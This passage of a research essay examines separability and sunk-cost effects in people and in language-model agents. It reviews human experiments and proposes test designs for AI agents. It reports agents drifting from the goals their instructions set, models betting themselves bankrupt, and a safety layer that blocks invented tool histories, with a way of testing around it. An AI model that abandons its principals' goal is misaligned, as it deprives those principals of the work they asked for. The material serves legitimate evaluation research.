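The newer models did worse when they had to continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with written reasoning, usually recognized the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal. Each condition had ten runs, and results for the same model often varied a lot.

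In another experiment, an agent maximized profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning kept maximizing profits. Someone who did not know about the edit might have mistaken this drift for steadiness. A tendency to continue whatever the record contains would explain both this result and why Qwen3-235B took over GPT-4o mini's drift. An agent with this tendency would probably also follow a plan swapped in from another run.

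These experiments measure whether an agent keeps a goal, which it can do while changing its plans every quarter. The version with a temporary goal is closer to a plan, since it fixes in advance what the agent should do later. But the experimenters chose what the agent should do, so this version too tests whether the agent follows an instruction.

### Why agents depart from their plans

An agent may leave a plan unfinished for at least four reasons. The plan may have lost its influence in a long context, the agent may be unable to carry it out, the agent may have learned something that justifies a change, or it may value the options differently when it reaches them. Only the last is the change of preference that economists study, and none of these experiments isolates it.

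A long context alone seems to cause little drift in most models. Arike and colleagues replaced the whole temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, and drift stayed low for most models. When they restored the original messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with meaningless text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents drift because they copy the pattern of their earlier behavior rather than because they lose track of distant instructions, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

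Reminders test more directly whether an agent skips steps because it has lost the text of its plan, but they also add emphasis. An agent may follow an instruction more readily after the tenth repetition even if it remembered the instruction all along. An evaluator could instead copy the run just before the missed step and ask the copy to state the plan. If the copy can state it and the original still skips the step, the agent had not lost the text.

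Forgetting a plan is also not enough to explain why an agent departs from it. An agent that forgets its plan has to decide again, and it should usually reach the same decision if its preferences and information are the same. In a long job, such as fixing a bug, it may not, because there are many reasonable approaches and the model may pick a different one. In a choice between two options, forgetting the plan matters mainly when the agent now prefers the other option.

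Agents can fail to carry out a plan because they lack the skill. When software enforced fixed lists on ALFWorld, the models could not skip ahead or change the plan, but they still completed the whole list within the allowed number of actions in only 54–73% of tasks. The remaining failures must come from steps the model could not carry out, plans that did not fit the house, or the limit on actions. Menon and colleagues found a similar problem in the version with a temporary goal. After the switch, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones, even though they had identified the new goal.

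Unclear instructions can also make an agent look unskilled. GPT-5 mini drifted from its goal after taking over GPT-4o mini's run when the instructions did not mention that the budget included stocks it already held. It followed the goal consistently when this was added to the instructions.

Agents sometimes depart from a plan because they learn something that gives them good reason to. This is probably the case when GPT-5 mini skips the reproduction test on easy bugs, and when an agent searching for a mug moves to the table after not finding it on the countertop. An evaluator can check this by telling the agent at the start what it would otherwise learn on the way and having it plan again. If the new plan matches what the agent did in the first run, the information explains the departure. None of these studies did this, although it would be easy in a simulated house, where the software records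 where everything is.

**A change in what the agent prefers.** In the coding and household tasks, every sensible agent wants the same result, a working patch or a clean mug, so its preferences are unlikely to change. The marshmallow task does involve a preference, but it includes no plan to compare with the choice. If a change of preference causes an agent to depart from its plan, the agent should move toward the option it takes when the same choice is presented alone. Slips and failures of skill should not particularly favor that option.

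The table shows what each explanation predicts for three changes to a test.

| Explanation | The agent sees its plan again just before the step | The agent gets the step alone, as a direct order | The agent knows all later news when it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is lost | Departs less often | Carries it out | Still departs |
| It lacks the skill | Still departs | Fails | Still departs |
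| It has a good reason to revise | Still departs | Carries it out if the step is still possible | Makes a different plan and keeps it |
| It values the options differently | Still departs, unless it treats the plan as an order | Carries it out | Still departs |

None of these six studies has an agent plan a choice between a safe and a risky option and then lets it choose freely. Such a test would rule out lack of skill as an explanation, because the agent only has to name one of two options. It would also rule out unforeseen news, because the agent can foresee a green square in the Nottingham tree. The four-arm test on that tree could then distinguish a lost plan from a change of preference.

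In such a test, the plan and the choice would be only a few lines apart, while an agent at work may do hours of other tasks between them. An evaluator can add a long stretch of unrelated work before the choice in every arm. The agent should actually do this work, taking actions and writing replies, because the filler that Arike and colleagues used had little effect on most of their models.

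## Ignoring branches that can no longer be reached

An agent's plan, its luck so far, and prizes it can no longer win can all affect its later choices. Separability requires the agent to ignore all three. Machina and McClennen deny that rationality requires separability, but an evaluator still needs to know whether an agent's past changes its choices, and in which direction.

### The formal requirement

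Take any decision tree *T* and any choice point *n* in it. Let *T*ₙ be the part of the tree that begins at *n*, cut off and presented as a new problem, and let *c*(*T*, *n*) be the option that the agent picks at *n* in tree *T*. In substance, Cubitt and colleagues define separability as

*c*(*T*, *n*) = *c*(*T*ₙ, *n*) for every *T* and *n*.

In the Nottingham tree, *n* is the choice after a green square, and *T*ₙ is the plain choice between £8 and the gamble.

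If two trees have different beginnings but the same remainder, an agent that satisfies separability makes the same choice in both, because in each it chooses as it would if the remainder were the whole tree. A tester can therefore compare the agent's choices in two such trees. If the choices differ, the agent violates separability, but matching choices don't rule out a violation, because both beginnings could have changed the agent's choice in the same way.

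### Opposite predictions about survivors

With common ratio preferences, Machina's back-tracking agent gambles more often after surviving the squares than it would if the choice stood alone.

A second theory, Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, makes the same prediction for a different reason. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, suggest that the reference point lags behind events. They illustrate this with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000. An outcome *d* euros above the reference point has the value *d*^0.88, and one *d* euros below it, −2.25 × *d*^0.88.

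| Earlier luck | Reference point | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | €50,000 | €44,169 |
| Good, and expectations are still low | €25,000 | €47,745 |
| Bad, and expectations are still high | €75,000 | €52,255 |

People are bolder after good luck than after no luck, because neither prize feels like a loss. Bad luck also makes them bolder, because both prizes then feel like losses and people tend to take risks to avoid a loss. A test that compared only lucky people with unlucky ones could therefore miss most of the effect.

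A student who has just found a green square is in the second row. She began with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing, so her expectations were low. Cubitt and colleagues point out that in this tree the theory could lead survivors to gamble either more or less, but it fits a common ratio effect only if they gamble more.

Research on mood predicts the reverse, because it has found that people put in a good mood, often with a small gift such as a bag of candy, become more cautious about risks that seem serious. Surviving the squares should also improve a student's mood and so make the student more cautious, in line with the maxim "don't push your luck". Six green squares should have a stronger effect than one, especially since the chance of hitting the losing square rises from 1 in 8 on the first pick to 1 in 3 on the sixth.

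| Theory | Survivors compared with people who saw no squares | Six picks compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Gamble equally often | Equally often |
| Back-tracking | Gamble more | Equally often |
| Slow-moving reference point | Gamble more | No prediction |
| Good mood | Gamble less | Less |

The middle rows assume common ratio preferences.

### What the Nottingham experiment found

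The table breaks down the 144 choices.

| Before the choice | Took part | Got to choose | Gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No squares | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| One pick | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| Six picks | 167 | 46 | 52% |

If separability held exactly, chance would produce differences at least this large about seven times in ten. The pattern also fits neither alternative. Survivors gambled slightly less than the others, contrary to back-tracking and the reference-point theory. Those who had survived six picks gambled slightly more than those who had survived one, contrary to the mood theory.

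Back-tracking would make no difference if subjects simply followed expected utility, but Cubitt and colleagues checked and found that they did not. In the unpaid questions, 55% of subjects departed from expected utility only in the direction of the common ratio effect.

Mood and back-tracking could also have cancelled each other out. The subjects' explanations provide some evidence on this, though hardly any mentioned the past. Among those who gambled, 13 of the 48 survivors said they had nothing to lose, compared with 4 of the 27 who had seen no squares. A lagging reference point would produce such a difference, but so could chance in groups this small.

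The result is often read as support for separability, but the experiment could have missed a sizable violation. Together, the two groups of survivors gambled 50% of the time, 6 percentage points less than the group without squares. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 23 points less to 11 points more. An experiment of this size would detect a true 10-point violation only about one time in five.

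The data do rule out back-tracking by every student. In the unpaid questions, cutting the probabilities to a fifth raised the share of gamblers by about 35 points. The squares cut the probabilities to a quarter, so if every student had counted the squares, the share should have risen by roughly as much, far above the upper limit of 11 points. But if only a quarter of the students had counted the squares, the rise would have been about 9 points, which the data allow.

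### Game shows and later experiments

Post and colleagues found evidence that past luck matters in a study of 151 contestants in the Dutch, German and American editions of *Deal or No Deal*. A contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, which hold known amounts of money in an unknown order. She opens the others in stages, and after each stage a banker offers to buy her briefcase for a sure sum.

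In round 7, a Dutch contestant named Frank opened the briefcase with the last large prize, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He then refused offers of 96% and 105% of the average. In the last round he turned down €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10. Susanne, a German contestant who had been very lucky, turned down €125,000 for an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000, and won €150,000.

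Post and colleagues sorted contestants in each round into losers, winners and a neutral group. In the Dutch edition, the neutral group accepted 31% of offers, winners 25% and losers 14%, even though the banker made losers relatively generous offers. A model with a slow-moving reference point correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for an expected utility model.

A test of separability requires people to face the same problem after different histories, but these contestants faced different problems. Frank had thousands at stake and Susanne more than a hundred thousand, and people often take more risks with smaller sums. The classification adds another difference, because a contestant counted as a winner if her average prize would stay high even after the worst possible next briefcase, so playing on was less risky for winners.

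The size of the stakes cannot easily explain why winners also became bolder. Dutch losers faced larger stakes on average than neutral contestants in the other two countries, yet only the losers were risk-seeking. The show therefore gives good reason to suspect that past luck matters. But as Cubitt and colleagues note, no contestant faces a late round without having played the earlier ones, and producers, hosts and audiences may affect what contestants do.

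Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling (2024), in *Consequential inconsistency in dynamic decision making*, report a more direct test. Their participants chose at each of two stages between a sure reward and a gamble with the same expected value, and only those who gambled at the first stage reached the second. At the second stage, participants took more risks after a good outcome than after a bad one, although the earlier outcome was irrelevant to the second choice. People who reached that stage probably liked gambling more than average, but chance decided which of them had good outcomes, so that preference does not explain the difference. Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling examine two explanations, the gambler's fallacy (the belief that luck is due to turn) and a shifting reference point. The gambler's fallacy in its usual form would make people bolder after bad luck, so a shifting reference point seems to fit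 better.

Studies also disagree about whether people take more or less risk after gains and losses. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019) reports more risk-taking after a gain and less after a loss, in a large experiment where people tended to choose lotteries with a small chance of a bad result. *Clean Slate* describes experiments by the economist Alex Imas in which people took more risks when a loss had been recorded but not yet paid, and fewer once they had paid it, a pattern called the realization effect. Comparing paid with unpaid losses comes closer to testing separability than comparing people before and after a loss. People in the paid and unpaid groups have lost the same amount, so if they also face the same remaining bets, they differ only in whether money has changed hands.

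Ruiz Martos found that forgone prizes can also matter. People probably violate separability in some settings, but the evidence doesn't support one general rule about how luck affects their choices.

### A history test for agents

An evaluator can give copies of an agent four different pasts and then the same final choice. K is again the sure £8, and M is the £14 gamble.

| Past | What happens before the choice between K and M |
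|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Neutral | The agent picks one of eight squares, which only sets the color of the page |
| Lucky | The agent picks one of eight squares. Six would have ended the task with nothing, but it picks one of the other two |
| Unlucky | The agent picks one of eight squares. Six would have ended the task with £30, but it picks one of the other two |

After each of these pasts, the agent has won nothing and faces the same two options. In the lucky and unlucky versions, the agent also has the same 0.25 chance of reaching the choice, and the wording can be identical except for one amount. The neutral version should be as long as the other two, and the evaluator should use it as the baseline for measuring the effects of luck.

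The unlucky version also distinguishes between two theories that make the same prediction about the original squares. An agent that back-tracks may become more cautious after missing the £30, because a plan to take K would have guaranteed it at least £8 whichever square it picked. People's answers to Raiffa's urn problem suggest that most of them value such guarantees. An agent with a slow-moving reference point would take more risk, because it expected £30 and would see both £8 and £14 as losses.

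A large number in the prompt could also influence a model by itself. The neutral version should therefore have a variant that mentions £30 incidentally, for instance as the price of an item the agent has read about. If this variant shifts choices as much as the missed prize does, the shift is due to the number rather than the luck.

### When the past is evidence

An agent should take its history into account when that history is evidence about what comes next. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that M pays with the stated probability of 0.8, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the probability is really 0.2. It then sees M fail to pay three times in a row. Three failures have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008 if the statement is true and 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the agent should now be 77% sure that the statement is false. Its estimate of M's chance of paying falls to about 0.34,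 which makes M worth £4.72 on average. Switching to K is then reasonable and violates no requirement of consistency.

In the history test, the squares give no information about M's odds, but an agent may suspect that the setting is rigged, and bad luck could strengthen that suspicion. The evaluator can copy the agent just before the choice and ask the copy how likely M is to pay. If the copies' estimates differ between the lucky and unlucky versions, a difference in the agent's choices may come from its beliefs about the future.

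Past results are useful evidence in most of an agent's real work. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) removed the list of already tested candidates from an agent's prompt but kept a statistical tool trained on the same data. The agent then explored more widely, and the effect on its performance varied between datasets. Since the tool still had the data, the agent may have been staying too close to earlier results just because they were in its prompt. But the comparison doesn't test separability, because the agent could no longer read those results directly and so had different information in the two versions.

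The same problem arises when an agent deals with others. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025), language model agents played a game in which the value of joining depended on how many others joined. Their choices depended on the game's history, and they came closer to the outcome that economic theory predicts when that history followed a simple trend. The theory treats the history as irrelevant because players who form correct expectations need only look ahead. But an agent that isn't sure how the other players reason can sensibly use their past behavior to predict their next move.

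### Loss-chasing on a slot machine

Loss-chasing means taking larger risks to win back what one has lost. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* tested six models for it with a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. Each game began with $100 and ended when the model stopped or went bankrupt. The models went bankrupt far more often in the half of the games where they chose how much to bet than in the half where every bet was $10.

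| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

These are small or older models, and the rates may not hold for current ones. Bankruptcy is also a poor measure of the influence of the past, since a model that bets large regardless of past results will go bankrupt too. The change in the bet after a loss, as a share of the model's balance, is more relevant. This share rose by 58% on average when models chose their bets, compared with 10% when bets were fixed.

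The researchers warn that some of this increase is arithmetic. For models with fixed bets, the share of the balance they bet rose only because the balance fell. This effect is larger for larger bets. A model that loses $30 out of $100 and bets $30 again goes from betting 30% of its balance to betting 43%, a relative increase of 43%.

The averaging method inflates the figure further because it counts every decrease as zero. Suppose a model ignores the past and bets either 10% or 20% of its balance at random. A quarter of the time it goes from 10% to 20%, which counts as an increase of 100%, and every other case counts as zero. The average increase is then 25%, whether the model has just won or lost. The models' actual increase after a win was 28%.

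The balance also affects what can happen next. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play poker. When they gave one player fewer chips and left everything else unchanged, most models became more cautious. Having less money can therefore change how a model plays even without a losing streak, so a test of loss-chasing has to hold the balance fixed.

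In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when the researchers fixed the bet at $70, 5% when the model named one bet of up to $70 for the whole game, and 85% when it could choose a new bet every round. This comparison does not isolate the decision after a loss, because the model's options also differ. After losing a fixed $70 bet, the model has $30 left and must risk all of it or stop, but if it can choose again, it can bet $5 instead. Its choices may therefore differ between conditions even if past losses have no effect on them.

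The model's beliefs about the odds are another difficulty. The basic prompt gave neither the chance of winning nor the payout, so the model's only evidence about the machine was the record of past rounds. Some versions suggested there might be a hidden pattern. Among prompts with the same number of added instructions, those that stated both numbers had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower, so missing information explains only part of the behavior.

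Some models also misjudged the odds they were given. Claude 3.5 Haiku described three losses in a row as "a potential cold streak", although its prompt gave the win rate as 30%. An agent that changes its bet because it believes in streaks is mispredicting the future, which needs a different fix from a preference that depends on the past. When the researchers told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping was best, the bankruptcy rate when models chose their own bets fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma, but only from 82% to 47% for Llama.

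In some versions, the prompt also included an instruction to set a target and base decisions on it. If the target is $100 and the model has fallen to $70, its instructions give it a reason to keep betting.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested language models for the realization effect. They described earlier gains and losses, either settled or still open, and asked the models for their next casino bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The bets depended on the history but did not follow the human pattern. The models bet more after larger settled losses, whereas people become more cautious after settled losses. However, the main analysis compared open losses with breaking even, and larger settled losses with a small one. It therefore measured the effect of losing more, which again can change how much money is left.

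Walsh and Barkett also found a pattern of internal activity in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, that distinguished settled from open outcomes, even in prompts they had not used to find it. Strengthening or weakening this pattern did not reliably change the model's bets, and the median change was zero at every strength. A model can thus encode a fact about its past without using it to choose, so an evaluator should look for violations of separability in the choices themselves.

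The slot machine could provide a much cleaner test if the evaluator wrote the history. Suppose a model starts with $100 and every past bet was $10, with a win adding $20 and a loss subtracting $10. One copy reads that it won the first round and then lost five, while another reads that it lost five rounds and then won the sixth. Both copies now have $70 after six rounds and one win, so they have the same options and the same evidence about the odds. If the prompt states the odds and says that every spin is independent, but the first copy still bets more than the second, it is chasing losses in a way that violates separability.

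## Ignoring costs already paid

Separability also applies to sunk costs, which are the money, time and effort that an agent has already spent and cannot recover. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) defines sunk-cost bias as the tendency to let past costs influence one's plans even when they no longer affect which plan is best. Researchers who study organizations describe a closely related pattern, escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a failing project because of what they have already put into it.

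*Beating Irrationality* (2011) describes a well-known example by the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer. People chose between two ski trips they had already paid for, a $100 trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. Most chose the $100 trip, although neither choice would recover the $150.

A sunk cost is something the agent or its principal (the person or company it works for) has already spent. A closed branch is a possibility that chance has ruled out, such as the losing squares in the Nottingham tree, and nobody may have spent anything on it. An agent can ignore one and still be influenced by the other.

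Machina's back-tracking agent, for example, gambles after a green square because it still counts the risk it ran. Suppose instead that there are no squares and its user has paid a £3 entry fee. The agent has no earlier risk to count, and the £3 is gone whether it takes the £8 or the gamble. Unless the fee changes its attitude to risk by making somebody poorer, it chooses as if there had been no fee. It therefore passes a test with sunk costs even though it fails one with closed branches.

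The opposite case is an agent that follows expected utility but avoids writing off past spending. The squares cost nothing, so they don't affect its choice. But if its user has bought a license for one software tool, the agent uses that tool even when a free one would do the job better.

### When continuing makes sense

Past spending often leaves less work to do. Suppose a finished database is worth £100 to a user and costs £120 to build. She should not start, but if she has already paid the first £60 by mistake, she should finish, because the remaining £60 buys something worth £100. Someone who received the half-built database as a gift should finish it too, so the reason to continue is that finishing costs less than the database is worth, not that £60 has already been spent.

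An agent can also learn from its past effort. Suppose a file is equally likely to be in any of ten folders, and an agent has searched seven without finding it. If the file certainly exists, the chance that it is in the next folder has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3. If there was only an even chance that the file existed, the failed searches lower that chance from 50% to 23%, but they still raise the chance of finding it in the next folder from 5% to 7.7%. The agent may reasonably go on or stop, depending on how much effort another search takes.

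Reputation is another reason to continue. A contractor who abandons jobs may lose future clients, and wanting to avoid that future cost looks like stubbornness. Explanations of why people escalate their commitment to a project include how close it seems to completion and how accountable they feel for starting it. Both can overlap with good reasons to continue, so an experimenter has to hold those reasons fixed.

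### Escalation in an investment task

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapts a 1976 experiment by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw, who found that people were most likely to put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. The paper reports four studies with 6,500 trials in total, all on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

In the first study, the model played a financial executive at a company with two divisions. In half of the runs, the model gave $10 million to one division, and in the other half, a predecessor had already done so. The model then read how that division had done over the five years after the investment and split another $20 million between the two. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

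| Who made the first investment | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The model gave the division less money after bad results, which is sensible because the results are evidence of how the division is doing. It gave slightly less still when it had made the failing investment itself, the opposite of what Staw found in people. But in those runs it was also told that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have caused the difference. The first investment was $10 million in every run, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have had more influence.

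In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. After bad results, it supported putting more money into the same division in 0 of 500 runs. The paper reports that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of all runs (520), but in 492 of these the vice president proposed moving the money to the other division.

The escalation occurred in the other two studies. In the third, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. They escalated in 46.2% of runs when one copy had the final say and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. The paper also lists 0.462 and 0.992 as the average shares of the money that the two groups gave to one division. Those shares would make the overall average about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. Because of this inconsistency, the 99.2% is weak evidence that discussion between equals causes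 escalation.

In the fourth study, the model played a vice president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The character was getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay, feared for his job and held stock options tied to the division. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of runs. Barkett and colleagues conclude that escalation depends on social and organizational context. But the study had no comparison group without the earlier commitment, and a newcomer with the same stock options might have made the same choice, since he would also have had a reason to want the division to recover.

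### Naming the experiment

A model may recognize a sunk-cost experiment from its training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by varying three features of the prompt. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the task as routine. It used either the textbook scenario (canonical) or an invented one with the same structure (counterfactual). It also described the model as agreeable, as skeptical, or not at all. Bose collected 160 answers for each of the twelve combinations.

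Bose ran the sunk-cost task only on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and measured how much more often the model continued a project when the prompt mentioned an earlier investment. The difference was zero in nine of the twelve combinations and between −1.9 and +0.6 percentage points in the other three. In people, the difference is about 35 points.

Naming the experiment did not produce a sunk-cost effect, but it did make the same model reproduce a famous result in another task. In that textbook task, several scripted participants gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never went along with them when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt called it a conformity experiment.

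However, Bose told the models outright in the sunk-cost prompts that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. A model that followed this advice would score zero, even if past spending would influence it in a closer decision. Bose also used only one canonical and one counterfactual scenario.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) show how such a lopsided choice can hide an effect. They tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 answers, but mentioning earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1% to 6–7% in Arkes and Blumer's original task, and from zero to about 9% in a rewritten one. A rise from 1% to 7.1% multiplies the odds by about 7.6. The same change in odds would turn an even choice into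 an 88% probability of investing, although they tested only investments that Jev clearly rejected.

Earlier results conflict too. Imperatrice and colleagues cite one study that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and another in which the effect's strength and direction varied between models and conditions. Combined scores do not help settle this. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, pools sunk cost with three other biases in its judgment score.

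### Staying on a dead end

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a record of past work instead of a sentence describing it. The agents had to answer questions from small collections of documents about fictional people and organizations. In each collection, one chain of four documents led to the answer and another led to a dead end. The agent's record began with ten searches it had supposedly made, either along the dead end or through unrelated documents. The agent could then make 12 tool calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the useful chain.

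After the unrelated searches, eight of the nine models switched every time, and the ninth, Qwen3-Next, switched 87% of the time. After the dead-end searches, Qwen3-Next's rate was 63.5 percentage points lower. The rates of seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were 3.6 to 17.4 points lower, and MiniMax M2.5's rate was the same.

Both records contained ten searches of about the same total length, so this comparison measures the effect of the earlier work's subject rather than its amount. Xiao and Yu also varied the number of dead-end searches. Qwen3-Next's switching fell sharply after only two dead-end searches, while the other models showed a smaller decline or none. But a longer dead end also gives the agent more names to follow up, which may reasonably seem promising. The prompt's instruction to continue "from where you left off" is also close to an instruction to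 stay on the same path.

In a separate comparison, the prompt described the same searches either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. Xiao and Yu detected no difference for any model. People seem to differ from the models, since *Beating Irrationality* cites experiments in which time already spent consistently affected people who were responsible for spending it.

Claude Fable 5 could not take the test with the ten searches, because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories. An evaluator may therefore have to let such a model run the searches itself. Xiao and Yu tried this in an exploratory version, where the results of the agent's first five searches steered it toward the dead end. Among runs that went on to a normal search, between 49% and 99% switched, depending on the model. The comparison is rough because many runs stopped before that point. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's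 runs reached it, compared with 99.5% of Opus 5's.

### A net that is already half full

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a goal-persistence task in which the model builds up the investment itself. The model has 300 rounds to fill as many fishing nets as it can. In each round it receives offers of crab, octopus and fish and accepts one. A net can hold only one kind of animal, so switching to another kind empties it. The offers change gradually and sometimes abruptly, which can make it worth starting again.

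Suppose a net has room for 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs, and the offers stay at 2 crabs or 6 fish per round. Filling the net with crabs takes seven more rounds, while starting again with fish takes six, so the player should switch. With 24 crabs in the net, filling it takes only five more rounds, so the player should stay. The earlier catch is therefore a good reason to continue, but not always a sufficient one.

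Molinaro and colleagues allow for this by calculating how much a player would gain from abandoning the current net. They estimate the player's indifference point, which is the gain at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch. An ideal player has an indifference point of zero, and a positive number means staying too long. Each model played 40 times.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
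|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no indifference point because it hardly ever switched. It gave up its first choice of animal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those 10. The table's general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

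Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people on either measure, or in how often it picked the best alternative after switching. Molinaro and colleagues caution that the data from the original human experiment were public, so Gemini may have trained on them. It may resemble people partly because it is imitating these particular players.

Staying too long can also have causes other than sunk costs. A player might dislike switching, misjudge the offers or, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeat one choice almost regardless of circumstances. A stricter test would compare players who each have 20 crabs, the same offers and the same number of rounds left, but who took either four or ten rounds to catch the crabs. If those who took ten rounds are less likely to switch, past effort is influencing the choice.

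Agents on longer tasks also persist for reasons unrelated to sunk costs. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small tool-using models identified a source's results as useless but mostly kept querying it, even when shown a running count of the failures. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research agents that never abandoned a failing project, although they could have handed it to a fresh copy with no record of the failure. However, they had to produce a paper and had no option to give up.

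Agents can also give up too soon. *Agon* (2026) reports that a research system dropped ideas after a first negative result, when a bug in the experiment was the more likely explanation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) separates the two errors in coding agents by finding the step at which an agent had enough evidence that it needed outside help. An agent that stops before that step has given up too soon, and one that continues past it has persisted too long. This measures judgment well, but a test of sunk costs also has to vary how much the agent has already spent.

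### Why the results differ

The studies that found no effect gave the model more information about its prospects. Bose's prompts named the better option, and Barkett and colleagues supplied five years of results for the division. In the search and fishing tasks, the agent had to work out for itself that its current path was poor. An agent that stays on a poor path may not have noticed that it is poor, in which case a better search strategy would help more than a warning about sunk costs.

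When a prompt asks whether to continue a project, it presents stopping as an option, and a model that knows about the sunk cost fallacy can easily give the expected answer. A working agent usually just picks its next action, and nothing prompts it to consider stopping. Good advice about a failing project is therefore weak evidence that the same model would abandon a failing project of its own.

It may also matter whether the agent made the investment or only read a sentence about it. Personal involvement can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini gave less to a failing division it had chosen, and Xiao and Yu found no effect of ownership. A detailed record of earlier steps may have more influence than responsibility for them. This would fit the goal-drift experiments, where agents seemed to continue the pattern of their past behavior.

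These explanations are hard to separate because the studies also used different models. An evaluator needs to vary one feature at a time on the same model.

### A crossed design

The records job needs only a small addition. Before it starts, the agent chooses between licenses for two methods, knowing only their names. A lottery then sets the price at 1 or 8 units of computing. The agent learns what the methods do only after paying. K always completes 8 records, while M completes 14 with probability *p* and none otherwise. The agent also learns that both methods are now free to use, so the license it bought gives it no advantage.

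The agent has 10 units left whichever price it paid, because the evaluator gives it a larger budget at the start when the price is high. The lottery ensures that the price carries no information about the method. The prompt also states that nobody will review the purchase, which removes the concern for reputation. The evaluator then varies three things independently:

- **The amount spent** is 1 or 8 units.
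- **The payer** is the agent or a previous agent whose job it has taken over.
- **The prospects** are set by *p*, which is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

Let *q* be the share of runs in which the agent uses the method with the purchased license. The sunk-cost effect is

*q*(8 units, payer, *p*) − *q*(1 unit, payer, *p*)

with the same payer and the same *p* in both terms. The other comparisons answer different questions.

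| Comparison | What stays the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 units and 1 unit | Payer and prospects | The sunk-cost effect |
| The agent paid and a previous agent paid | Amount and prospects | The effect of responsibility |
| The sunk-cost effect with each payer | Prospects | Whether responsibility strengthens the sunk-cost effect |
| High *p* and low *p* | Amount and payer | A reasonable response to prospects |

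To separate a sunk-cost effect from loss-chasing, the purchased license should be for K in half of the runs and for M in the other half. An agent that wants to win back the 8 units will favor the risky method M whichever license it bought, while an agent with a sunk-cost bias will favor the method it paid for. The prompt should also describe the payment the same way throughout, because the realization effect that Walsh and Barkett tested depends on whether a loss is settled.

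The evaluator can fork the agent just after it picks a license, since chance determines both the price and the assignment of K and M. Each copy has made the same purchase for the same reasons. For the runs with a previous agent, the evaluator can give a fresh agent the same record and attribute it to someone else.

The invented figures below show why several values of *p* are necessary. They give the share of runs that use M when the agent itself bought the license for M.

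| Chance that M works | License cost 1 unit | License cost 8 units | Sunk-cost effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 9% | 6 points |
| 0.6 | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| 0.7 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 0.8 | 85% | 94% | 9 points |

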